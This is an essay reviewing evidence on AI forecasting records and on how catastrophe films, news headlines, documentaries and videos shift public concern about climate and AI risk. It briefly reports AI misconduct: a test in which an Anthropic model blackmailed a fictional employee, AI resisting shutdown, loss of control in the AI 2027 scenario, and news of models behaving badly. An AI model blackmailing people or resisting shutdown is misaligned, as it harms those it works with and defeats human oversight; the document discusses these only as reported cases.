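Much of the older record of AI prediction looks like prophecy. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would match human abilities. The dates were little better than guesses and did not converge over time. Excluding dates after 2100, experts' predictions varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of the predictions placed the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, which is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember to check.

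Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for the popular accusation that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, much as many prophets have expected the end in their own lifetimes.

The main explanation offered for the poor record of AI predictions is lack of feedback. Experts improve when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts that a machine will be built in 25 years has to wait most of a career to find out. Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass human researchers within about a year, so they will get feedback much sooner.

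The largest test so far has produced mixed results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, who had excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

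Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk. Predicting next year's test results well is therefore little evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk can be trusted.

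If governments respond to a forecast of disaster by slowing AI down, the disaster may not happen, and the forecast may look wrong even if it helped prevent it. Forecasters can add a condition, such as "if nobody slows down", but then nobody can score the forecast if somebody does. A prophet whose apocalypse fails to arrive can also claim that it was averted, as Martin did when she said that her group's light had saved the world. Outsiders can tell the forecaster's claim from the prophet's only if they can check what the slowdown changed.

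Some forecasts also use terms too vague for anyone to judge whether the prediction came true. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which readers could interpret only by studying the paper closely. The 2022 tournament dealt with a similar problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Anyone will be able to score those answers, but the result will depend on what Bostrom says.

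## What catastrophe films change in their viewers

Researchers can measure how people change after watching a catastrophe film. The film could affect how much the danger worries them (*concern*), how probable they think it is (*judged likelihood*), how well they understand how it works (*factual understanding*), and what they do about it or say they intend to do (*action*). A film can increase one of these while reducing another. *The Day After Tomorrow*, the best-studied film, left British viewers more worried about climate change on average, but less inclined to think they would experience it in their own lifetimes.

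### A climate film as a test case

Roland Emmerich released *The Day After Tomorrow* in May 2004. In the film, a climate scientist warns the American vice president, who objects that cutting emissions would cost too much. Global warming then shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age begins almost at once. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) estimates that 70 to 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September.

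People argued about this film much as they argue about *The Terminator*. Many climate scientists feared that it would trivialise climate change and lead the public to dismiss it, while environmental groups hoped it would win them support. This dispute led researchers to question viewers at cinemas, which the AI dispute has not done.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, visited a cinema in Norwich, England, five times over eight days in June 2004 and recruited 404 people who had just bought tickets. Each filled in a questionnaire before the film and was supposed to return a nearly identical one afterwards. Only 306 did, and five of those questionnaires were incomplete, so the results come from 301 people. Eleven of them joined focus groups a month later.

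Reusswig and colleagues used the same method in six German cities, including Berlin and Munich, and matched the two questionnaires for 1,118 people. About four weeks later they reached 149 people by telephone and could link 101 of them to their earlier answers.

In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz compared people who had seen the film with people who had not. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes two nationally representative surveys, one a week before the release and the other four weeks later. The later survey included extra viewers to make the comparison more reliable.

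| | Norwich, same people before and after | Six German cities, same people before and after | United States, viewers against non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | "Extremely dangerous" for humanity: 56% both times | 83% against 72% concerned |
| Judged likelihood | Climate change in own lifetime: fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | "Very probable": fell from 42% to 26% | More intense storms likely within 50 years: over 80% against 72% |
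| Factual understanding | No test of climate knowledge | 90% said they had learned something; no test of accuracy | Viewers more likely to believe that warming could cause an ice age |
| Action | 44% meant to do more than before | No significant change in whether people thought they personally could do something | Viewers more likely to say they would change their behaviour |

### More worried but less convinced

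The changes in Norwich were small. After the film, 26% of viewers were more concerned about climate change, 12% were less concerned and 61% gave the same answer as before. Average concern rose by about a fifth of a *standard deviation*, a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another, and judged likelihood fell by about an eighth. Concern also rose for radioactive waste and the loss of species, but not significantly for terrorism, AIDS or poverty, so the film seems to have made people worry about the environment in general.

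Judged likelihood fell more in Germany. After the film, 310 people thought climate change was less probable than they had before, 119 thought it was more probable, and 674 gave the same answer. Most of those who lowered their estimate moved only from "very probable" to "rather probable".

German viewers' general sense of danger hardly changed, but the share who thought climate change extremely dangerous for Germany rose from 22% to 32%. One passage in the German report describes this as a fall, which contradicts the table above it. The film is set mostly in America but also shows a sudden freeze in Scotland, which may have made the danger seem closer to German viewers.

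Filmgoers in both countries came to see climate change as less likely, which fits poorly with the theory that vivid scenes make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a film about accidental nuclear war would have that effect.

Some viewers did not believe what they saw. "How can you freeze the world in a day?" asked one member of the Norwich focus groups. Lowe and colleagues suggest that people came to associate climate change with extreme events that looked like science fiction.

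Reusswig and colleagues doubt that disbelief is the whole explanation, since only about 10% of their viewers called the film pure fiction, while about 80% thought it exaggerated but had a sound scientific core. They suggest that viewers expected climate change to be slow, warm and far away, and were surprised to see it shown as sudden, cold and close to home. This may have made them less sure that climate change, as they now pictured it, would happen. The researchers call this explanation highly speculative, but it fits viewers' answers about what they had learned, many of which concerned oceans and ice.

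If they are right, the film may have changed what people meant by "climate change" more than what they believed about it. After the film, viewers in Norwich rated the sudden change it depicts at 4.34 on the eight-point scale and experiencing climate change in their lifetimes at 5.32. If some of them now had sudden change in mind when they answered the general question, its average would fall even if nobody had changed their mind about gradual warming. A researcher could check this by asking about a defined event, such as a rise of two degrees by a certain year.

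The Norwich question was also limited to the viewer's own lifetime, so people may have expected the danger to come later instead of doubting it. Focus group members generally agreed that climate change would affect later generations more than their own, and expected those generations to cope. The Budapest interviews about AI showed the same temporal distancing.

A person can reasonably worry more about an event while thinking it less likely, if they also come to think it would do more harm. Suppose that before a film, a viewer thinks an event is 90% likely and rates its harm at 10. Afterward, they think it is 80% likely but rate its harm at 15. The probability multiplied by the harm has risen from 9 to 12.

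People can also worry without any such calculation. One focus group member spent about a month after watching the horror film *28 Days Later* wondering how to protect a family from zombies, and said *The Day After Tomorrow* had done only "what every film does to me".

Neither team had a control group. Reusswig and colleagues wanted one but lacked the time and money. Without a group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated film, nobody can tell how much of the change came from answering the questions twice in one evening. The fall in judged likelihood is more credible because two teams found it independently, but both used the same design and would share any errors it produced.

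### What viewers learned

Only 10% of the German filmgoers said they had learned nothing new. Asked for an example of what they had learned, 22% mentioned ways to limit climate change, which the film hardly discusses. Another 19% mentioned ocean currents, 15% sudden cold or an ice age, and 8% how quickly the climate can change.

Some of these lessons were wrong. Warming could disrupt the current, but Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *What's After the Day After Tomorrow* explains that most scientists were studying a possible cooling around the North Atlantic, not a global ice age. Geologists consider even a change that takes a decade abrupt, and ice sheets can't melt in weeks. A viewer could learn from the same scene that the current matters, which is true, and that an ice age would follow, which is false.

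Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge tested what filmgoers knew, questioning some before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen it were less likely to understand the science correctly, but were willing to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing emissions.

The share of German respondents who held humans alone responsible for climate change fell slightly, from 48% to 44%, while the share who blamed both humans and nature rose from 49% to 53%. Reusswig and colleagues think this is because the film says little about causes and presents nature as a kind of monster.

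In Norwich, 83% of viewers could say that fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic caused the disaster in the film. This shows that they remembered the plot, but it is weak evidence of what they knew about the climate. One participant complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Warning viewers about specific errors before the film might have helped, as it did in the experiments with history films.

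### From intentions to action

Most of the evidence on action is what viewers said they would do. After the film, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they already did things to reduce climate change and would try to do more, 25% said they would start with small things, and fewer than 5% thought there was no point. Lowe and colleagues conclude that some viewers were more motivated than before, but they don't publish matching figures from the first questionnaire. They also accept that people may have given the answers they thought respectable.

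The share of German viewers who thought that humanity could still hold back climate change, at least partly, rose from 45% before the film to 55% afterwards. They became less fatalistic even though nobody in the film prevents the disaster. But the film did not significantly change whether they thought they could do anything personally, and more of them came to think that government and business should play a big part.

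According to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*, American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to say they would choose a fuel-efficient car next time. None of the surveys tracked what people bought.

One study, by Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz, measured behaviour by collecting visitor numbers for six websites about global warming between April and June 2004. Leiserowitz's later essay *The Day After Tomorrow* reports that traffic was higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Because the increase began before the film opened, advertising and news coverage must have caused at least part of it. Two of the organisations that built special websites opened them only around the release date, so they missed the first week of interest.

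Some members of the Norwich groups wanted to act but did not know how. One recycled more. Another thought of giving up driving, but said "I like my car". A third said the film had finished without telling people what they could do, and that the BBC would have ended with some advice. Viewers worried about AI would have the same difficulty, with even fewer obvious things to do at home.

### How long the effects lasted

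Norwich viewers' sense of urgency had faded within a month. Several focus group members said everyday life had taken over, and one expected to forget about the problem until something else reminded them of it. The eleven participants were probably more interested in the environment than the average viewer, so other viewers may have forgotten sooner.

Doubts about the probability of climate change lasted longer. Of 99 Germans who answered the question about probability on all three occasions, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 did so straight afterwards, and 33 did so about four weeks later. The number who thought it rather improbable rose from 4 to 7 and then to 11. The sample was small and consisted of people who volunteered their telephone numbers, but there is no sign that their estimates had returned to the earlier level.

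Another effect did reverse. Before the film, 41 people in the telephone group said that protecting the climate was "not all that expensive". Only 29 said so afterwards, but 52 did when asked later by telephone. An opinion that changes this much in a month may depend less on the film than on the setting or on whether people answer on paper or aloud.

Fading urgency and lasting doubt are the worst combination for anyone who hopes a film will alert the public to a danger. The evidence that this happened is thin, because the two effects were found in different countries. Leiserowitz planned a third American survey for four months after the release, which could have provided more evidence, but his essay gives no separate results from it.

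### Who chose to see the film

Leiserowitz is much more confident than the European researchers. He writes that the study made clear a narrative film can have "social impact at scale", and reports that viewers were more worried about climate change than non-viewers, more supportive of climate policy and more willing to change their behaviour. He was writing in an essay for a collection that promotes entertainment with a social purpose.

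People chose whether to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, and those who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to go. If so, viewers would be more concerned than non-viewers even if the film had no effect. According to Big Think, earlier research on films such as *Fahrenheit 9/11* found that they mainly attracted people who already agreed with them and strengthened those people's beliefs.

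Leiserowitz adjusted for differences in politics and demographics, but two people of the same age, education and party can still differ in how much they worried about the climate before the film came out. The size of this difference between viewers and non-viewers may also depend on the country. In Germany, 36% of viewers gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming, compared with 5% in Norwich, where most said they had liked the trailer. But the German interviewers had introduced their survey as one about the climate, which may have prompted that answer, while the Norwich team said only that they came from the local university.

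Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also understate the film's influence, because people who never saw it still came across the argument about it in the news. Big Think reproduces figures from Leiserowitz's study showing that global warming got far more news coverage around the film than around a major report by the UN's climate panel. If that coverage also made non-viewers more concerned, the gap between them and viewers would shrink.

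Even if the film caused the whole gap in concern, its direct effect on national concern was modest. Leiserowitz says about 10% of Americans saw it, so an extra 11 percentage points of concern among them would add about one point to the national figure.

### Nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans, close to half the country, watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town slowly die of radiation sickness. Self-selection was a smaller problem with an audience that large. Pollsters found little change in opinions on defence policy after the broadcast.

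That finding concerns policy opinions, so it does not rule out an effect on how much people worried or how well they understood what a nuclear war would do. Any change would also be hard to attribute to the film alone, because weeks of publicity preceded it and ABC followed it with a live discussion between Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and others.

Concern can also lead to different kinds of action. Ronald Reagan, who saw the film in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped this feeling would turn people against nuclear weapons. Reagan concluded that the country had to do everything it could to prevent a nuclear war and to have a deterrent.

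### The "killer robots" experiment

Researchers cannot assume that the results for climate films also apply to AI films. *The Day After Tomorrow* takes place in a recognisable present, while many stories about AI are set in a distant or fantastic future. In 2014 David Rapp and colleagues found that readers used facts from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used facts from stories with everyday settings.

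Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about their opinions of autonomous weapons, and summarise the study in Good Authority. Some questions called the weapons "killer robots", and others did not. They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. Half the sample answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards.

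Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, where support for a ban campaign did not change when the question used the campaign's name. She concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the words, though she thought the label did affect news coverage. When people explained in their own words why they opposed the weapons, few cited science fiction. They wrote mostly about moral and tactical problems.

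Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people. Among the most devoted viewers, opposition was stronger still when they were asked about films first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, like those between science fiction viewing and attitudes to AI in general. The effect of question order is better evidence of influence, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance, so another team would need to replicate this one.

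The overall result is good evidence against the charge that campaigners frighten the public with a name, but weaker evidence about films. With about 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would not have been statistically significant. Reading a list of titles is also a much milder treatment than spending two hours in a cinema. People who already knew the plots may have had them in mind whichever order the questions came in.

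All of these results concern opposition to a type of weapon, the closest of the four outcomes to action. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons on principle without thinking a machine revolt is likely, so we can't infer from the experiment whether science fiction fans expect one.

### An experiment with a friendly robot

Psychologists have also shown people a complete film about a robot, though not a catastrophe film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two comedies released in 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, a care robot befriends an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has built a time machine, contains no robots. The final sample was 56 students, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21.

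Random assignment prevents self-selection. The control film also addresses the weakness of the cinema studies, because the two groups watched light science fiction films of about the same length and found them equally absorbing.

Students who saw *Robot & Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large about 16 days later. Appel and colleagues measured how well the students thought they understood care robots, but did not test whether they knew anything accurate about real ones. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether they could name chores a robot might do for an old person, and the film had just shown them a robot doing such chores.

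The film had no measurable effect, on average, on people's willingness to use robots, though the paper's abstract could easily give readers the impression that it also made them more willing. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 points two weeks later, and chance could easily explain both. The first estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds, so the study was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction.

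Appel and colleagues instead found an *indirect effect*, one that runs through other measured variables. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that such robots fitted their values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Each link was statistically significant, and so was the indirect effect as a whole.

However, only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations, and the last is close to circular. One question about values asked whether people were reluctant to imagine robots that support the elderly, and one about willingness asked whether they could imagine using such a robot when they were old. People reluctant to imagine such robots will tend to say they would not use one.

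Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot may attract some people and repel others, leaving the average unchanged. They accept that a film in which the technology punishes human arrogance might have a more negative effect. Researchers could easily run the same experiment with *The Terminator*, except that it would be hard to find students who do not already know the story.

### Dystopias and political violence

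Many stories about a terrible future are about resistance, and these stories seem to affect what viewers consider justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, the genre of *The Hunger Games*. In all three, the fiction made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified.

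Jones and Paris also found no evidence that dystopian fiction reduced people's trust in government or their sense that they could influence politics, although such stories are commonly believed to make people cynical. A critic who looked only for cynicism would have concluded that the stories had no political effect.

Saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. A questionnaire given soon after a story may also measure a mood that later fades, as the urgency did in Norwich.

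The result may not apply to films about AI, because dystopian heroes usually fight a cruel government, which gives viewers a human enemy and a familiar cause. In a film about a machine revolt, the enemy is often a computer that nobody can vote out or overthrow. But some AI films offer human targets. The heroes of *Terminator 2* break into a company and blow up its laboratory to prevent a future war, and the audience is meant to cheer. Researchers could use Jones and Paris's methods to test whether watching such films makes viewers more willing to excuse an attack on a real AI company.

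## What headlines, documentaries and public events teach about AI risk

Articles, videos and talks about AI catastrophe usually make people rate it as more likely or more worrying, at least for the next few minutes. It is less clear whether they teach people anything, because nearly all the studies of factual popularisations about AI have measured persuasion, meaning changes in what people believe or how much they worry. Understanding means being able to explain why something might happen, what the claim rests on and what would count against it. A person can raise their estimate from 10% to 50% without understanding anything new, and may lower it after following an argument.

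### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

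Catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The same headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. The strongest sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. Its published figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a large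 distraction effect is unlikely. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

This is good evidence about individual readers, but it does not settle the complaint. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about biased software, and regulators have limited staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

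### Articles and videos

Alexia Georgiadis tested longer material for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks. Her 500 American and Dutch participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and about 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. Videos were somewhat more effective than articles.

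In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose most, by 11 percentage points, in response to one of the bluntest items, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development. It rose about 4 points in response to another *Time* article, on why uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever.

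The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. An item from *The Economist* led 52% of the people who saw it to add AI to their lists or move it up, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. But the outlets ran different material, and one of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI. Only 50 people saw each item, so chance could also explain much of the difference. A better test would show people the same article under different outlets' names.

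Neither round had a control group or a later follow-up. People asked to list causes of extinction right after watching a video about AI will probably mention AI, if only because it is fresh in their minds. The results are therefore better evidence that people noticed the message than that they believed it, and they don't show whether people could explain it.

### Who names AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory also uses its question about extinction to track awareness over time. It counts people as aware if they name AI, robots or computers among their three events before seeing any material. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share as 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published after the summer of 2026, puts the share at 34%.

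The Observatory thinks the latest rise may reflect faster AI progress and news that summer of AI models behaving badly. If so, real incidents may have contributed more to the rise than any documentary did.

Each survey sampled about 300 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. These participants may follow technology more closely than other Americans. Even with samples this small, the rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 12% to 15% could be. The Observatory calls the method rough and says that some participants do not take the questions seriously.

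Readers of the December survey also objected that someone can know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory replied that few people have three other serious worries about extinction. That is doubtful, because nuclear war, pandemics and climate change could easily fill the list. The measure also can't distinguish people who understand the argument from people who write "robots" because they remember *The Terminator*.

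People can also believe in the danger without giving it much priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two.

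### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

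Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which looks like a large change mainly because the median could move only in large steps. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

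People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew more and people who knew less gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher ones. They may have been hearing strong arguments for the first time, and may also have known fewer of the counterarguments. The fall in experts' estimates comes from only two people.

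Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the general link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker could also make people surer than they should be. Respondents were not asked to explain an argument, so the results cannot distinguish greater clarity from overconfidence.

The 70% figure is a poor guide to what other people think, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Also before the talk, 93% of them agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey.

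Self-selection is less of a problem for measuring the change than for measuring the starting level, though people willing to spend an evening on the subject may be easier to convince. Another 40 people answered only the first survey and may have been less impressed. The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher is about to become a father and asks people who work on AI whether this is a good time to have a child. He hears from people who fear extinction, then from optimists, people concerned about the harm AI does now, and the heads of three AI companies.

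The film explains some of what the *Terminator* films leave out. According to Mowshowitz's *Movie Review*, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish introduces instrumental convergence by pointing out that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. He also compares people to ants in the way of a new road. But Mowshowitz does not remember the word "alignment" appearing, and he would have liked more on whether China and other countries could agree to slow down.

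Reviewers with very different views noticed that Roher rarely challenges the people he interviews. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, considers this a strength. The optimists say little more than that earlier technology turned out well, and he thinks viewers can see how weak that argument is.

Other reviewers thought the film didn't help viewers. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call it a vehicle for hype and complain that nobody checked the facts. Bender, who appears in the film, preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about the history behind AI and the harm that building it does to workers and the environment. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* describes a screening where a panel of academics agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that benefit AI companies. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how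 we can survive an uncertain AI future* says the film suits people who occasionally use ChatGPT, but should have included more from critics such as Timnit Gebru.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who regards fear of AI extinction as a panic, criticises the documentary in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. In one of the examples, Roher asks about a test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee, and Ladish says the model learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts first. Both statements can be true, but viewers who don't know about the set-up will probably think the behaviour was more spontaneous than it was.

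Weiss-Blatt is less convincing when she disputes the claim that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. She replies that consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to AI, but those laws mostly govern how companies use AI, and the claim was about developing it.

Weiss-Blatt also accuses the film of false balance, saying it presents fringe views as equal to well-supported ones. That charge requires some agreement about which views are fringe, but AI experts disagree so much that reviewers using the same standard could reach opposite verdicts, depending on which experts they trusted.

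Viewers have the same difficulty. In the film, the campaigner Tristan Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think their children "won't see high school". The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* repeats this and takes it seriously because the people who are afraid know far more about the subject than the rest of us. That may be a sensible reason to worry, but it relies on the speakers' standing, as a prophecy does, so the reviewer could have been just as worried without following any argument.

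*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $1.27 million in two weeks, according to The Numbers. At $10 to $15 a ticket, that is roughly 85,000 to 130,000 people, not counting those who watched at home. Apple TV lists 49 of 56 critics' reviews as favourable, and a cinema listing gives an audience score of 87%. These scores come from people who chose to see and rate the film, and they measure enjoyment, not persuasion or understanding.

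### *AI 2027* as a video

The most successful popularisation of an expert scenario so far is probably Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), a video about *AI 2027* made by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. About a million people visited the scenario's web page in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. The video's makers had expected at most 50,000 views, but it had 8.9 million by December 2025 and passed 10 million a few months later.

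According to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), the team's video about *AI 2027* took nine weeks to make and cost about $160,000, including staff time. Messinger credits its success partly to the topic, since a BBC video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and partly to its cinematic look and emotional ending. The video also tells a story, which people feel compelled to finish.

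Most viewers did not finish the video, though. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of its length. Even so, viewers had spent 1.4 million hours watching it by December 2025, at least six times as long as cinema audiences spent watching *The AI Doc*.

The video covers loss of control, the race between developers and the concentration of power, and suggests what viewers can do. Critics say it leaves out how much the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. Messinger reports that commenters found it too speculative or alarmist and disliked its focus on rivalry between America and China. Others thought it exaggerated what language models can do. Matt Reardon objected mainly that it did not make an argument, which matters because a story can show how an AI might take over without giving viewers a reason to think it will.

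Nobody knows how the video affected its audience. Messinger writes that the team lacks good data on who watches or whether watching changes their behaviour. Views, likes and hours watched measure attention, which is necessary for persuasion or understanding but does not guarantee either.

### Whether facts do better than fiction

Factual accounts for the public seem to raise people's estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, while *The Day After Tomorrow* lowered estimates of the likelihood of climate change among viewers in Norwich and in Germany. The comparison is weak because the subjects differ, most of the studies lacked a control group, researchers questioned nearly everyone immediately afterwards, and people who choose a lecture on extinction differ from those who choose a disaster film.

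A fair test would randomly assign people to watch *The AI Doc*, a *Terminator* film or something unrelated. To measure persuasion, researchers could ask how likely a specific disaster is by a given year. To measure understanding, they could ask why an AI system might resist shutdown even if it hates nobody, which assumption in *AI 2027* matters most, and what evidence would make its ending seem less likely. Asking viewers which of a film's claims were backed by evidence would test Mowshowitz's expectation that they notice weak arguments. Repeating the questions a month later would show what people remembered.

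The two measures could easily give different results. Someone might learn from a documentary that capable AI could resist shutdown, and also how uncertain this is, yet finish with the same estimate of the risk as before. Most existing studies would record this as no effect.

### Near harms or plain talk of extinction

Campaigners for stricter AI rules disagree about whether to mention extinction. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI risk, thinks they should lead with harms close to people's lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they cannot relate to their own experience.

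They also tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked the theme fourth of six.

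The method measures relative preference, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages persuaded most people. Participants were also guessing what would move them to act, not actually signing a petition or contacting a politician. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The most popular theme may therefore produce less political action than you would expect from its score.

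These results are compatible with the Observatory's, because an article about extinction can raise people's estimates of the risk and still be less likely than a message about children to make them write to a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend using the availability heuristic. They argue that stories of suicides linked to chatbots help raise AI as a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". This may persuade people, but critics blame films for distorting people's sense of risk in the same way. A campaign could win support for good rules while leaving people with a less accurate picture of the danger.

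The best argument for speaking plainly about extinction is that a campaign about near-term harms may win the wrong policies. Rules on chatbots for children would do little to stop a company from losing control of a system like Agent-4. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that public pressure over everyday concerns makes politicians more willing to regulate AI in general, but their study does not test this.

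The team behind the *AI 2027* video moved towards stating its message more directly. In March 2026 it released another video, about the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd (2026) explain in *New Video* that the earlier videos had been "circling around the central message".

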